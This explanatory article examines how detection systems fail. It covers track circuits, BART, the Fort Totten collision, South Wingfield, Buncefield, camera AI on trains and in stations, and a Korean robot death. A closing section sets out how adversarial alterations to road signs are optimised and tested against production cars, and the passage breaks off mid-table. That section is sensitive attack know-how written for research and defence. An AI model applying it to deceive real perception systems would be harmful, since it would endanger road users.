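| Train in the section | Almost none | Red |
| Broken wire | None | Red |
| Dead battery | None | Red |
| Train in the section, stray current at the coil | Normal | Green |

The signal shows green only while the detection equipment indicates that the track is empty, so a broken wire or a dead battery prevents a green light just as a train would.

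As the last row shows, any strong enough current will hold up the arm, wherever it comes from. Rust on the rails can cause a similar failure by insulating them from the wheels, so the current still reaches the coil when a train is present. The design therefore protects well against faults that remove a signal, but much less well against faults that add one or leave one in place.

### A wrong speed command at Fremont

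San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) opened in 1972 with automatic trains. Equipment on each train decoded speed commands and set the train's speed to match. On 2 October, three weeks after the opening, a train should have slowed for Fremont station, at the end of the line, but its equipment turned a low speed command into a high one. The train sped through the station, left the rails and hit a sandpile meant to stop trains that overran.

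Hickman (1994), in *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART*, cites an investigation for California's legislature, which found that equipment on the train had misidentified the command. Friedlander (1975), in *Fixing BART*, blames a crystal oscillator, a part that produces the steady beat electronic equipment uses to measure time.

Designers can count on a relay to drop when it loses power, but a faulty oscillator may keep running at the wrong rate instead of stopping. As an invented example, suppose that ten pulses a second mean 25 mph and twenty mean 70 mph. If the train's clock runs at half speed, each of its seconds lasts two real ones, so the decoder counts twenty pulses when it receives the 25 mph code. Twenty is also a valid code, so the decoder sets the speed to 70 mph. Receiving no command would be much safer, since designers can make a train stop when that happens.

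BART's developers had some warning. According to Hickman, a 1971 hazard analysis had found that a train might act on a higher speed command than it should, but the main contractor had not investigated this further by the time of the accident. In tests before the opening, trains had also run through stations at 50 mph when they should have stopped. Hickman adds that BART's managers were under heavy political pressure to start carrying passengers.

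BART attributes the accident to a "computer failure" and says it led to a redesign of train control. Part of the remedy, according to Friedlander, was a million-dollar backup for the automatic protection system, added after a report by an expert panel. The backup was needed for other faults besides the bad oscillator. Friedlander's *Bigger bugs in Bart?* mentions a study by the research organisation Battelle, which found that several simultaneous circuit failures in the train detection system could also create danger. In January 1975 a BART train carrying no passengers had a fatal collision with a maintenance vehicle of a type the system could not detect.

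In *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development* (1973), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that state agencies and transit authorities "abandon the concept of fail-safe design" for urban railways in favour of what it called modern methods of safety management and analysis.

This was a sensible criticism of BART, because fail-safe design works best when every part has a known way of failing, and an oscillator does not. As general advice, it probably went too far. A relay that drops when it loses power is still useful, as long as nobody assumes that the electronics connected to it will also fail safely.

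### A train that disappeared in Washington

The Washington metro had a more elaborate track circuit. A transmitter in a nearby control room sent a coded audio-frequency signal into the rails at one end of a section, and a receiver at the other end picked it up. If the signal was strong enough and had the right code, the receiver energised a relay to mark the section as clear. A train's wheels diverted the signal, which de-energised the relay and marked the section as occupied. The code added protection because an ordinary stray current was unlikely to match it.

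NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how a false signal made an occupied track appear empty. An amplifier in the transmitter produced unwanted bursts of oscillation, which reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails. The bursts occurred only while the transmitter was sending, so they had the same timing as the real code. The receiver accepted them, and the relay stayed up, as it would for an empty track. The relay worked correctly when investigators tested it afterwards.

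On the afternoon of 22 June 2009, train 214 was moving slowly towards Fort Totten station, behind another train, when it entered a faulty section of track 738 feet (225 metres) long. The control system sent speed commands only to sections where it had detected a train. It no longer detected train 214, so the train received no command. As a safety measure, the train treated a missing command as 0 mph, and it stopped entirely inside the section, where the system couldn't detect it.

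Train 112 was following under automatic control. It had already stopped once, and its driver had told the passengers that another train was ahead. At 4:57:20 p.m., the system had no record of a train in front and commanded a speed of 55 mph (89 km/h). Electrical recordings indicate that the collision happened about 48 seconds later. Investigators found the driver's emergency brake button pressed in. The driver and eight other people on the train died, and 52 people went to hospital.

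By then the section had failed to detect almost every train for five days. Trains that entered it at normal speed lost their commands and coasted into the next section, where they received commands again. At 55 mph the front of a train crosses the 738-foot section in about nine seconds, and investigators found no record that any driver had reported the interruption. According to *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, an online post that reproduces the investigators' findings, train 214 stopped before it reached the next section because its driver was controlling it by hand, well below the speed that the system allowed.

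### Repairs, tests and 8,000 alarms a week

The five days began early on 17 June, when a crew replaced the device that fed the signal into the rails. They had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to get the relay to pick up. In later tests, the oscillation prevented a train from being detected at 55% power but not at 30% or 60%, so simply raising or lowering the power was not a reliable fix.

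The standard check was to lay a 0.06-ohm connection across the rails, to imitate a train's wheels, and see whether the relay dropped. The crew leader said her team had done this at three points and that the circuit had passed each time. But when NTSB investigators tested the circuit after the accident, it detected the connection at the transmitter end, missed it in the middle and detected it only intermittently at the receiver end. Maintenance staff who came later on 17 June used a single connection near the transmitter, the one place where the circuit worked. The circuit passed, and they took that as proof that it was safe.

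The circuit had also been "bobbing", or repeatedly showing trains that weren't there, for much of the previous 18 months. These right-side failures were a sign that something was wrong. The control centre opened a work order for the bobbing on 17 June, but nobody acted on it in the five days before the collision. Maintenance staff completed 48 other work orders in that time, and a manager said that jobs affecting train movements took priority.

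The display software in the control centre detected that the circuit was inconsistent with its neighbours and raised an alarm each time. But across the network, it raised about 5,000 alarms a week for circuits that wrongly showed a train and 3,000 for circuits that wrongly showed none, an average of one every 76 seconds. The metro's operator, the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), classed these alarms as minor, and the software cleared them automatically after 60 seconds.

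The software also created more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week from false detections. To remove them, it deleted any train from the display without an alarm if all the train's sections had shown clear for 30 seconds. That rule could delete a real train that had stopped in a faulty section.

### The near misses four years earlier

WMATA had a similar failure earlier, on 7 June 2005, when a train stopped in a tunnel near Rosslyn station on a section of track that didn't detect it. The driver of the next train, which was running automatically, saw it and braked, stopping about 50 feet (15 metres) short. When the trains moved forward, his train stopped in the same faulty section, and the driver of the train behind him also had to brake, stopping about 20 feet (6 metres) away.

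WMATA's engineers suspected a fault between two cables. They replaced every part of the Rosslyn circuit without finding a definite cause. When NTSB investigators tested the old modules in 2009, they found the same kind of oscillation as at Fort Totten. Archived data showed that the circuit had been failing to detect trains since at least 1988, the earliest year with records.

After 2005, the engineers wrote a useful program that searched the stored data for trains that had vanished. Its rule was that a train can't completely leave one section less than three seconds after entering the next. A four-car train is about 300 feet (91 metres) long and takes 3.7 seconds to pass a point at 55 mph, so a section that clears faster than that has probably stopped detecting a train that is still there. WMATA also wrote a stricter test for track circuits, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed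 had heard of it. The NTSB said the test would have exposed the fault at Fort Totten before the accident.

After the collision, WMATA had its drivers take over acceleration and braking on every train, while the automatic system continued to limit their speed. A false clear could no longer accelerate a train by itself, but the detection was still unrepaired and the speed limits still depended on the track circuits. By the end of 2009 technicians had tested 1,482 circuits and found the same type of oscillation in 82. In eight of these the oscillation was strong enough to need correction, and adjusting the transmitter's power was sufficient. That fix looks fragile, because a power adjustment had set off the fault at Fort Totten.

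Replacing the electronics seems to have worked better. Another circuit near Fort Totten kept failing to detect trains from December 2007, even after several replacements of its trackside parts. In August 2009 WMATA replaced its transmitter and receiver modules, and the records showed no further detection failures up to the start of January. METRO Magazine reports that NTSB also asked WMATA to check regularly that its electronic components were working within their design limits.

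### Crossed wires at South Wingfield

At about 7 a.m. on 26 October 2022, a train between Derby and Chesterfield passed a green signal at 100 mph (161 km/h), but the next signal was red. A driver would normally pass a yellow signal first, warning them to slow down. Stopping from that speed takes about 1,000 metres at 1 metre per second squared, a plausible rate for a train braking hard. The train ran about 760 metres past the red signal, according to *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield* (2023), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

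About 17 minutes later another train approached the same signal. The Chesterfield train was still standing in the section beyond, so the signal should have been red, but it was yellow. The driver passed it at about 20 mph (32 km/h), saw tail lights ahead and stopped about 75 metres behind them.

The wires for the red and yellow lamps had been swapped when workers disconnected and reconnected the signal's cable during track work the night before. For the first train, the system had apparently selected yellow, which is why the previous signal was green, but the red lamp lit instead. Once that train had stopped beyond the signal, the system selected red and the yellow lamp lit. The system's selections were correct, and nothing in RAIB's account suggests that the track circuits misread anything.

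Nobody was hurt, partly because of what the signallers and the second driver did. At 20 mph, a train braking at the same rate stops in about 40 metres. At 60 mph (97 km/h), it would need about 360 metres, so a driver who first saw the tail lights at a similar distance would have hit the other train.

Staff had tested the signal after the work without finding the fault. RAIB attributes this to time pressure, the tester's workload and possibly unfamiliarity with the equipment. It also found that Network Rail checked the quality of testing by its own staff but had not yet extended those checks to contractors. In one of its five recommendations, RAIB asks Network Rail to give testers a way to record each step when they test a signal's colours. A tester who has to write down which colour the system selected and which lamp lit would be much more likely to notice if they differ.

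### Other failures on British railways

RAIB's *Wrong side failures of signalling* (2023), published before the final report on South Wingfield, places that incident in a longer series. In 1988 a loose, redundant wire touched other circuitry at Clapham Junction in London and prevented a signal from turning red. A train ran into the one in front, and 35 people died. The railway then introduced much stricter rules for designing, installing and testing signalling, which still apply. RAIB has since investigated six incidents in which people applied those rules incorrectly.

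- **Cardiff, 2016.** The plans for new signalling left out some old equipment that crews should have removed. When the line reopened, a passenger train was routed over a set of points that nothing held in place.
- **London Waterloo, 2017.** Testers added temporary wiring to get round a problem and left it in place. The signalling no longer controlled one set of points, which sent a passenger train into a stationary engineering train at low speed.
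- **Dalwhinnie, 2021.** A replacement machine for moving points contained electrical connections that should have been removed. Nine months after its installation, a train derailed.

At Clapham, Waterloo, Dalwhinnie and South Wingfield, somebody had recently worked on the equipment or had left a mistake in it during earlier work. Right-side protection covers a broken wire, but an extra connection can defeat it by supplying current where the designer expected none. RAIB found no lack of commitment to safety among the people involved. It concluded that they had departed from procedures that they were qualified to follow and that would have prevented the events. That is probably true, but a procedure that experienced staff repeatedly fail to follow under time pressure may need changing too. The six incidents do not show how often such failures happen, because RAIB selected them for their lessons.

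On 20 October 2017, after an automatic restart, the signalling computer for the Cambrian lines in Wales did not load the temporary speed restrictions. The system could not distinguish missing restrictions from an unrestricted line, so four trains ran without them. One approached a level crossing far too fast for the crossing to give road users enough warning. The same fault made the signallers' display show incorrect data, so it did not reveal the problem.

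Switching off a doubtful system can also create risk. Network Rail took a set of warning lights out of service at Hockham Road level crossing in Norfolk because it could not establish that their software was reliable enough. Road users then had to telephone the signaller before crossing. RAIB found that this change contributed to a 2016 collision between a train and a tractor, which seriously injured the tractor driver.

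### The tank that seemed to stop filling

The Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire stored petrol and aviation fuel from three pipelines. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. An automatic gauge displayed the level in the control room and was supposed to set off three alarms as the tank filled. An independent high-level switch, set above the three alarm levels, was meant to sound a final alarm and close the pipeline valves.

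The official account is *Buncefield*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate such sites as the Competent Authority. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck at 3:05 a.m. The displayed level stayed below all three alarm points, so none of the alarms went off. Staff relied on alarms to tell them when to act. They monitored several tanks on one screen, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows.

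Petrol started to spill from the roof vents at 5:37, and the high-level switch did nothing. A cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across and exploded at 6:01, just after somebody pressed the fire alarm. A spark from the firewater pump starting up probably ignited it. More than 40 people were injured. Nobody died, largely by luck, since the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days and engulfed more than 20 tanks. Fuel and firefighting foam polluted the chalk beneath the site, a source of drinking water.

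The switch had failed because of a missing padlock. It had a lever for testing, with three positions:

| Lever position | Effect on the switch in Tank 912 |
|---|---|
| Raised | Sets off the alarm, as a test |
| Horizontal | Normal operation |
| Lowered | Disables the switch |

The switch was also sold for detecting low levels, and the lever's lowered position was for that use. It served no purpose on this tank. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor who installed the switch left it off, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering. After a test, the lever could stay down or fall by itself.

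The switch was of a type that can be quite well protected against electrical faults. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, which covers large tanks with switches from the same manufacturer, says that such switches are normally used in "de-energise" mode, in which a loss of current triggers the alarm, much as it turns a railway signal red. A cut wire would therefore trigger the alarm, but a lowered lever leaves the alarm circuit intact and in its normal state.

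The gauge had already stuck 14 times since 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor, who never identified the cause. They did not record the 14 failures in the site's defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck. The gauge was unreliable and the switch was often inoperable, yet the depot relied heavily on each to cover for the other.

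The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, which is a better remedy than a reminder to fit padlocks because it removes the dangerous position. Regulators and industry agreed higher standards for large petrol stores. Five companies were convicted. The Competent Authority lists fines and costs that add up to about £8.4 million, while HSE's *Buncefield response* gives the total as almost £10 million. The switch's manufacturer and the contractor were fined £1,000 each.

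### Why the equipment accepted the readings

The false readings in these cases were all possible values, unlike a tank level of 140%, which a control system can easily reject. A high speed command is normal on a fast stretch of line, most sections of track are clear most of the time, yellow is a standard signal colour, and tanks often stay at one level for hours. The equipment had no built-in reason to reject these readings, just as a car has none when it reads a 20 limit as 70.

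Each reading would have looked wrong next to another piece of information, however.

| Place | False reading | True state | Comparison that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont | High speed command | Low speed command | Speed sent and speed decoded |
| Washington | Clear track | A train standing on it | Trains entering the section and trains leaving it |
| South Wingfield | Yellow signal | System had selected red | Colour selected and lamp lit |
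| Buncefield | Steady level | Rising level | Flow in the pipeline and change in level |

For most of the night at Buncefield, the pipeline delivered about 550 cubic metres an hour. If all of it went into Tank 912 and nothing came out, the level should have risen by 1% of the tank's capacity every six and a half minutes. A check that compared the gauge reading with this expected rise and allowed a 2% discrepancy would have raised an alarm within about a quarter of an hour, more than two hours before the tank overflowed. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging system could make this comparison, but the depot had not upgraded, and its supervisors could not see this pipeline's flow rate directly.

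Such comparisons also produce false alarms. A tank's level may stay steady while a pipeline fills it because lorries are drawing fuel from it at the same time. The check has to count both the fuel entering the tank and the fuel leaving it, and an error in either measurement can set off an alarm.

The same problem would have been much worse in Washington. The software set train speeds using only which sections were occupied at that moment. A rule that kept a train on record until it appeared in the next section, much like sign memory in a car, would have held train 112 back. But the network was producing over 1,000 ghost trains a week, about six an hour. If the rule had kept those on record too, it would have stopped real trains all over the city, and WMATA would probably have switched it off.

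About 100 of the network's roughly 3,000 track circuits produced most of both kinds of alarm. Repairing those circuits first would have removed most of the false alarms, and an alarm for a vanished train would then have been rare enough for controllers to investigate. WMATA had treated the bobbing circuits as a scheduling nuisance, but their false alarms also prevented anyone from using the evidence of a missing train.

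## Cameras on trains, in stations and on industrial robots

A working track circuit detects trains, but not a person, a fallen tree or a lorry stuck on a level crossing. On most railways a driver watches for those. Driverless railways have existed since the 1970s, mainly because their builders found ways to keep such hazards off the track. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, explain that it is safe to assume the line is clear on metros with restricted track access and platform doors. Trains on these metros need the positions of other trains and a speed to follow, but they have little need for sensors that watch the track ahead.

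Ordinary railways rarely meet those conditions. They have level crossings, open platforms and open yards where staff sort and join wagons, and trams share the street with cars. A driverless train on such a line would need sensors to detect obstacles and plants growing into its path. It would also have to read the signals, unless the signalling system sent its commands straight to the cab.

### Why rail is harder than road for a camera

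A car braking moderately from 100 km/h needs about 130 metres to stop, while a train braking hard from the same speed needs about 390. From 160 km/h, as at South Wingfield, the train needs about 1,000 metres, and it can't steer around obstacles. If a car camera shows a 75 cm road sign as 10 pixels wide at 200 metres, it would show a person half a metre wide as little more than one pixel wide at 1,000 metres, and a 30 cm signal lamp as less than one. A longer lens enlarges the image but narrows the view, so the track can leave the frame on a curve.

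Signals are easier to handle than people on the track, because a yellow signal usually warns the driver about a red one further on, while a person appears without any such warning. Müller and Schmidt (2024) point out in *Beyond object identification* that a train's long braking distance usually leaves too little time to wait for an unclear situation to become clear.

Train drivers also rely on memory. Two union safety officials interviewed for *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) said that a driver has to know where the signals and level crossings are kilometres before reacting to them. Learning a new route takes weeks or even months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. A stored map could give software the same knowledge, and it should go out of date more slowly than a road map because signals seldom move. The study's eight interviewees were recruited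 through ASLEF, a British rail union, which may help explain why few wanted to remove the driver. They did welcome technology that would help drivers read signs and signals.

Parallel tracks can each have their own signal, which makes it harder to tell which one applies to the train. Neighbouring tracks are often only about 4 metres apart. From 500 metres away, that spacing covers less than half a degree of the camera's view, and on a curve the signal for the next track may appear straight ahead. A map helps only if the system has identified which track the train is on. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by a whole track, and software that measures the train's movement from its own video may not detect which way the train went at a set of points.

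A system that recognised every object perfectly still could not do all of a train driver's work. Müller and Schmidt showed 33 train drivers pictures of possible obstacles and asked them to rate the risk of a collision and explain their ratings. When a picture contained people, the drivers reasoned about what those people were doing and thinking. A detector may correctly label everyone on a platform as "person", but that label is not enough to decide whether to brake, and a train that braked for all of them could not keep to its timetable. The interviews used still images and the drivers' own explanations, so they show what drivers consider but not how often they judge correctly.

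### A signal reader tested in simulation

KI-LOK, a project funded by the German government, tested ways to protect a train from the errors of its camera software. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, simulated a train crossing a small yard, where signals show either stop or permission to proceed. The system had three parts:

- **A neural network.** The team took YOLOv8, a widely used detector, and trained it further to find the signals and read them.
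- **A checker.** This runtime monitor cuts the detected signal out of the image and uses conventional image processing, such as tracing outlines, to look for the features a real signal should have. If it doesn't find them, it rejects the detection.
- **A map of signal positions.** The train ignores any signal detected where the map lists none. If the network detects nothing where the map does list a signal, the train stops in front of it.

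A mathematical model of the yard tracked the train, the points and the signals, and determined when a situation became dangerous. The team had already proved that the train's control rules were safe if perception was perfect, so any danger in these runs should come from perception errors.

At each step, the computer picked a random video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signal, and passed it to the network. The train then had a 75% chance of moving forward. Otherwise, something in the yard changed, such as a signal. A run ended when a dangerous situation arose or when the train reached a stop signal or the end of the route. The team made 500 runs in each of six settings.

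| Map | Detections checked | Distance travelled (model units) | Safe runs | Correct detections in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 6.4 | 100% | None |
| No | Permission signals only | 6.1 | 100% | None |
| No | All | 221.2 | 63.2% | 2,335 |
| Yes | None | 247.8 | 82.8% | 9,155 |
| Yes | Permission signals only | 247.0 | 80.4% | 8,929 |
| Yes | All | 216.8 | 63.0% | 2,094 |

The network alone was 100% safe because the train hardly moved. In every run, the network detected a stop signal that was not there, and the train halted before it was close enough for the network to read a real one.

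Either safeguard alone was enough to get the train moving. With only the checker, every false detection was rejected, but 184 of the 500 runs still ended in danger. With only the map, 86 runs ended in danger. The network produced more than 20,000 false detections in that setup, but the train ignored them wherever the map listed no signal.

One would expect both safeguards together to do better than either alone, but they did no better than the checker by itself. Gruteser and colleagues replayed the runs and found the reason:

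1. The train approaches a signal that shows permission. The network reads it correctly and the checker accepts the reading.
2. The map's rule is now satisfied, because the software has found a signal where it expected one.
3. The signal changes back to stop.
4. The network may read the stop signal correctly, but the checker rejects the reading.
5. The train still has its earlier permission, and drives past the signal.

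The checker was particularly poor at confirming stop signals. With the map in use, checking every detection cut the number of correct detections from 9,155 to 2,094. When the team exempted stop signals from the check, the number rose to 8,929, so nearly all the lost detections must have been of stop signals.

An invented example shows how much such rejections can matter. Suppose the network finds a stop signal in 60% of images, and the train passes the signal only if the software misses it in five images in a row. If the misses are independent, the train has about a 1% chance of passing the signal. If the checker then rejects three-quarters of the correct readings, only 15% of images produce an accepted stop signal, and that chance rises to 44%.

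A checker that can only reject detections cannot recover signals that the network has missed. Wrongly rejecting a permission signal delays the train, which is a right-side failure, but wrongly rejecting a stop signal removes protection, so it made sense to exempt stop signals. With the map, the exemption raised the share of safe runs from 63.0% to 80.4%. The map alone reached 82.8%, and the difference of 12 runs in 500 could easily be chance, so the checker added no measurable benefit once the map was in place.

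The remaining danger came from stop signals that the network missed, and the team concluded that the map rule needs to protect better against these. One remedy would be to let a permission expire within a second or two unless the software confirms it again. This would prevent the problem described above, but the train would make more unnecessary stops.

These percentages are not accident rates. The simulation probably makes the sequence that defeated the combined safeguards more common than it is on a real railway. Something in the simulated yard changed in about one in four steps, whereas a real signaller rarely puts a signal back to stop in front of an approaching train.

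In other ways, sampled images may make the task too easy. The computer drew a fresh image at each step, but on a real approach a dirty lens or a low sun can spoil every image for several seconds. The images came from videos of one track, so they included only the weather and light in those recordings. The detector also gave no distance or direction, and the team placed every detection at a fixed distance ahead of the train. The experiment therefore could not test whether the software would assign a signal to the right track.

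Gruteser and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet simulated real train rides. They had some success with a commercial train simulator but found it complicated to connect to their model. Their experiment still exposed a harmful interaction between two safeguards before anyone fitted them to a train.

### What the rail benchmark measures

KI-LOK's network had to work in one small yard. RAIL-BENCH, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, compares networks on images from many places. It has five tasks: detecting objects, finding the rails, marking vegetation, following people from one image to the next, and working out the train's movement from video. Bätz and colleagues published results for the first three tasks.

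The object task used 2,500 images, including 500 kept for testing. The test images come from different locations than the training images, which makes the scores more informative than a test on familiar scenery. The best detector, DINO-DETR, had an average precision of 39.6 out of 100 for large objects in clear view, and 20.8 when small and mostly hidden objects were included.

The next table uses a more lenient version of the measure, in which a roughly placed box counts as correct. The first column shows the same detector after training only on a large collection of everyday photographs, and the second after further training on RAIL-BENCH's images.

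| Object | Everyday photographs only | With rail images |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Train | 34.7 | 48.4 |
| Road vehicle | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Signal | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 15.3 |

Training on rail images more than doubled the detector's score for signals. It also improved the detection of people, even though the detector had already been trained on thousands of ordinary pictures of them. A score of 35.1 for signals is far too low for a train to rely on the detector alone, but it does not mean that the detector misses 65% of signals, because average precision also accounts for false detections.

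The rail-finding networks often find pieces of rail without joining them up correctly. The best network scored 59.2 when the measure gave credit for each correctly placed piece, but no network scored above 35.4 when it had to find whole rails. A train needs the pieces joined correctly to identify its own track among parallel ones.

The best network's vegetation markings overlapped with the true areas by 90% across whole images, but by only 60% between the rails, where plants matter most. The same network scored 17% there when trained on an older rail dataset, which did not label plants on the track as vegetation. The figures for the area between the rails are rough because they come from only 65 images.

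RAIL-BENCH does not test whether a network can read what a signal shows, although Bätz and colleagues list this among the things automated trains need to do. A network gets full marks for drawing a box round a red signal even if it would have read it as green. There is also no task for matching a signal to its track. Separate French and German collections of signal images exist, but the French one contains many near-identical pictures. RAIL-BENCH's test for following people has only four scenes, each lasting 18 to 25 seconds, and its test for measuring the train's movement uses only daylight recordings.

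Neither Gruteser and colleagues nor Bätz and colleagues describe an accident caused by a rail vision system. This is weak evidence that such systems are safe, because neither paper set out to collect accidents and probably few trains on open lines act on a camera's reading without a driver.

### The camera trial at Willesden Green

Cameras in stations usually alert staff instead of controlling a train, so a misreading does less direct harm. In 2022 and 2023, Transport for London (TfL) connected the existing security cameras at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, to image-recognition software. The software could reportedly look for up to 77 kinds of event, of which TfL used 11 (O'Malley, *Test tube*). Those 11 included people too close to the platform edge, people who had fallen, wheelchair users who might need help, and passengers who pushed through or climbed over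 the ticket gates. The software sent alerts to tablets that staff carried.

One of the two kinds of error O'Malley describes is that the software flagged children as fare evaders until the system was adjusted. He doesn't explain why, but young children travel free with an adult, and a child following a parent through a gate moves much like somebody dodging a fare. If that was the cause, the software detected the movement correctly but misclassified it as fare evasion.

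The other error was that the software sometimes raised an alert for people who had simply put their arms up. Aggression is hard to recognise in video, so the developers had trained the software to detect raised arms, which are common in violent situations. Detecting raised arms must also miss threats that people make with their arms down, though O'Malley mentions no such case. It did allow staff who could not reach a radio to call for help by raising their arms.

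A false aggression alert sends staff on a short, unnecessary walk, but a false fare alert could do a passenger more harm because TfL's enforcement team received data on suspected fare evaders to help it build cases against them.

The trial also provided no evidence of how well the system detects real weapons. A police officer brought guns to the station to help train the software, but no real incident occurred during the trial. O'Malley gives no error rates for the other alerts. TfL told him that it was considering a second phase and would consult local communities before any wider use.

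A second London trial is more relevant to driverless trains. *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* describes cameras at Custom House station on the Docklands Light Railway, where trains run automatically past open platforms. The software checks the rails for people and objects other than trains, and alerts the control centre if it detects any. Staff decide whether to step in, so the cameras provide some of the protection of platform doors, but only if somebody responds in time.

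### The robot death in South Korea

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his 40s at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor when its arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt.

The first reports blamed a misreading. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that police believed the sensor had mistaken the man for a box. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) repeated a similar account from the Yonhap news agency, and the story spread as a case of artificial intelligence failing to tell a person from a box.

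Police officials contradicted that version within two days. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), Kang Jin-gi, who headed investigations at the local police station, said the robot simply picked up boxes and had no advanced artificial intelligence. A second official, speaking anonymously, said security footage showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which probably triggered the machine. He added that it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

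Police have confirmed how the man died, why he was there and what kind of machine killed him. The claim that he was holding a box rests on one unnamed official's description of the footage. The Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* adds that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine, but police were still examining its design and possible defects. If they later reached a final conclusion, it has had little publicity. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 599*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, still repeats the report that the robot could not distinguish the man from a box.

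The second version is more credible because it comes later and cites footage. It also points to a different fault. If the sensor misidentified the man as a box, a better sensor might have saved him. But if he was holding a box, the sensor detected it correctly, and more accurate box recognition would not have helped, because the robot had no reading indicating that a person was within reach.

Keeping people away from a moving arm protects them in either case. *재해사례연구 기계분야*, a Korean series of machinery accident studies, describes a similar death in the same province in April 2002. A robot that moved parts between presses had stopped, and a worker went in to check a sensor. The robot started and knocked his head against a press. Nobody had cut the power, and the machine had neither a fence nor an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. The study recommends all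 three precautions and leaving such checks to experienced staff.

CBS News and Daily Herald do not mention whether the Goseong robot had a fence or an interlock, or why it could move while the man was beside it. Those facts would explain more about his death than how the sensor classified him. Both outlets also report that in March 2023 a robot in Gunsan crushed and seriously injured a worker who was also examining the machine. People who inspect a robot, often because they already suspect a sensor fault, have to enter the space that everyone else stays out of.

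## Signs altered to mislead machines

Researchers have for years altered signs on purpose to make software misread them, whereas nobody was trying to deceive the machine in the cases so far. Some of these adversarial alterations have also worked on production cars, but most had no effect in the broadest test of such cars.

### How a search finds a misleading change

Dirt changes a picture of a sign more or less at random, and random changes mostly cancel out. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and a 1% change in the brightness of any one of them moves the network's score for "stop" by 0.001 points, up or down. If dirt changes every pixel by 1% at random, the total effect is typically about 0.1 points. If somebody makes changes of the same size but chooses each one to lower the score, the score falls by 10 points. "Stop" could then go from 5 points ahead of the next-highest label to 5 points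 behind it, and its probability from 99.3% to 0.7%.

An attacker who has the network's internal numbers can calculate which way to change each pixel to mislead the network most. The attacker changes the picture slightly in those directions, recalculates and repeats. Yan and Yin describe this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the most damaging change within a fixed size limit.

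A change that works in one picture may fail from further away or in different light. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, therefore average the result over many simulated views of the sign. In general form, the search chooses δ to

maximise (1/N) × Σ L(f(tᵢ(x + δ)), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The picture of the unaltered sign |
| δ | The change to the picture |
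| tᵢ | The i-th simulated view, with its own distance, angle and light |
| N | The number of simulated views |
| Σ | The sum over all N views |
| f | The network, which turns a picture into a reading |
| y | The true reading |
| L | The loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from y |
| ‖δ‖ | The size of the change |
| ε | The largest change the attacker allows |

To make the software mistake the sign for a particular different one, the attacker replaces y with that false reading and minimizes the loss.

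Changes to a real sign must be larger than changes to a digital file, because printing and photography lose fine detail. Attackers also want people not to notice the changes, so their search for an alteration that works may penalise visible differences from the original. Ji and colleagues found that altering more of the sign misled the software more often but was easier to see. They also say there is still no widely accepted explanation of why such alterations work.

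Carmakers do not publish their neural networks, so an attacker would normally have to design the change to a sign using a public network and hope for what researchers call transfer, where the same change also misleads the network in the car.

### The altered stop signs of 2018

The best-known early method is RP2, short for "robust physical perturbations". Ji and colleagues credit its inventors, Kevin Eykholt and others, with the first study of how well traffic-sign classifiers withstand such attacks. Eykholt's team searched for changes that would work under a range of physical conditions, then printed them and applied them to real signs, which the classifier misread.

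In a second paper in 2018, the team attacked detectors, which have the harder task of finding the sign in the scene. By then, news sites had already reported that altered street signs could confuse self-driving cars. But *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) notes that the detector paper included no test on a commercial system. It lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 in which physical attacks made software miss real signs or detect signs that weren't there. Only two of these tested a commercial vehicle, each using a single model, and one did not identify the model.

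### Tests on four production cars

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, presented their own tests at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they named five models without revealing which four they had tested. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed-limit signs. One car, which the team calls C2, could read both.

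The team tried three methods for hiding a sign: RP2, a 2019 method called SIB and a 2022 method called FTE. They designed each alteration on two public networks. This gave six attacks for each of the five sign-reading functions, or 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove the car towards the sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. All the cars read the unaltered signs correctly every time.

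| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
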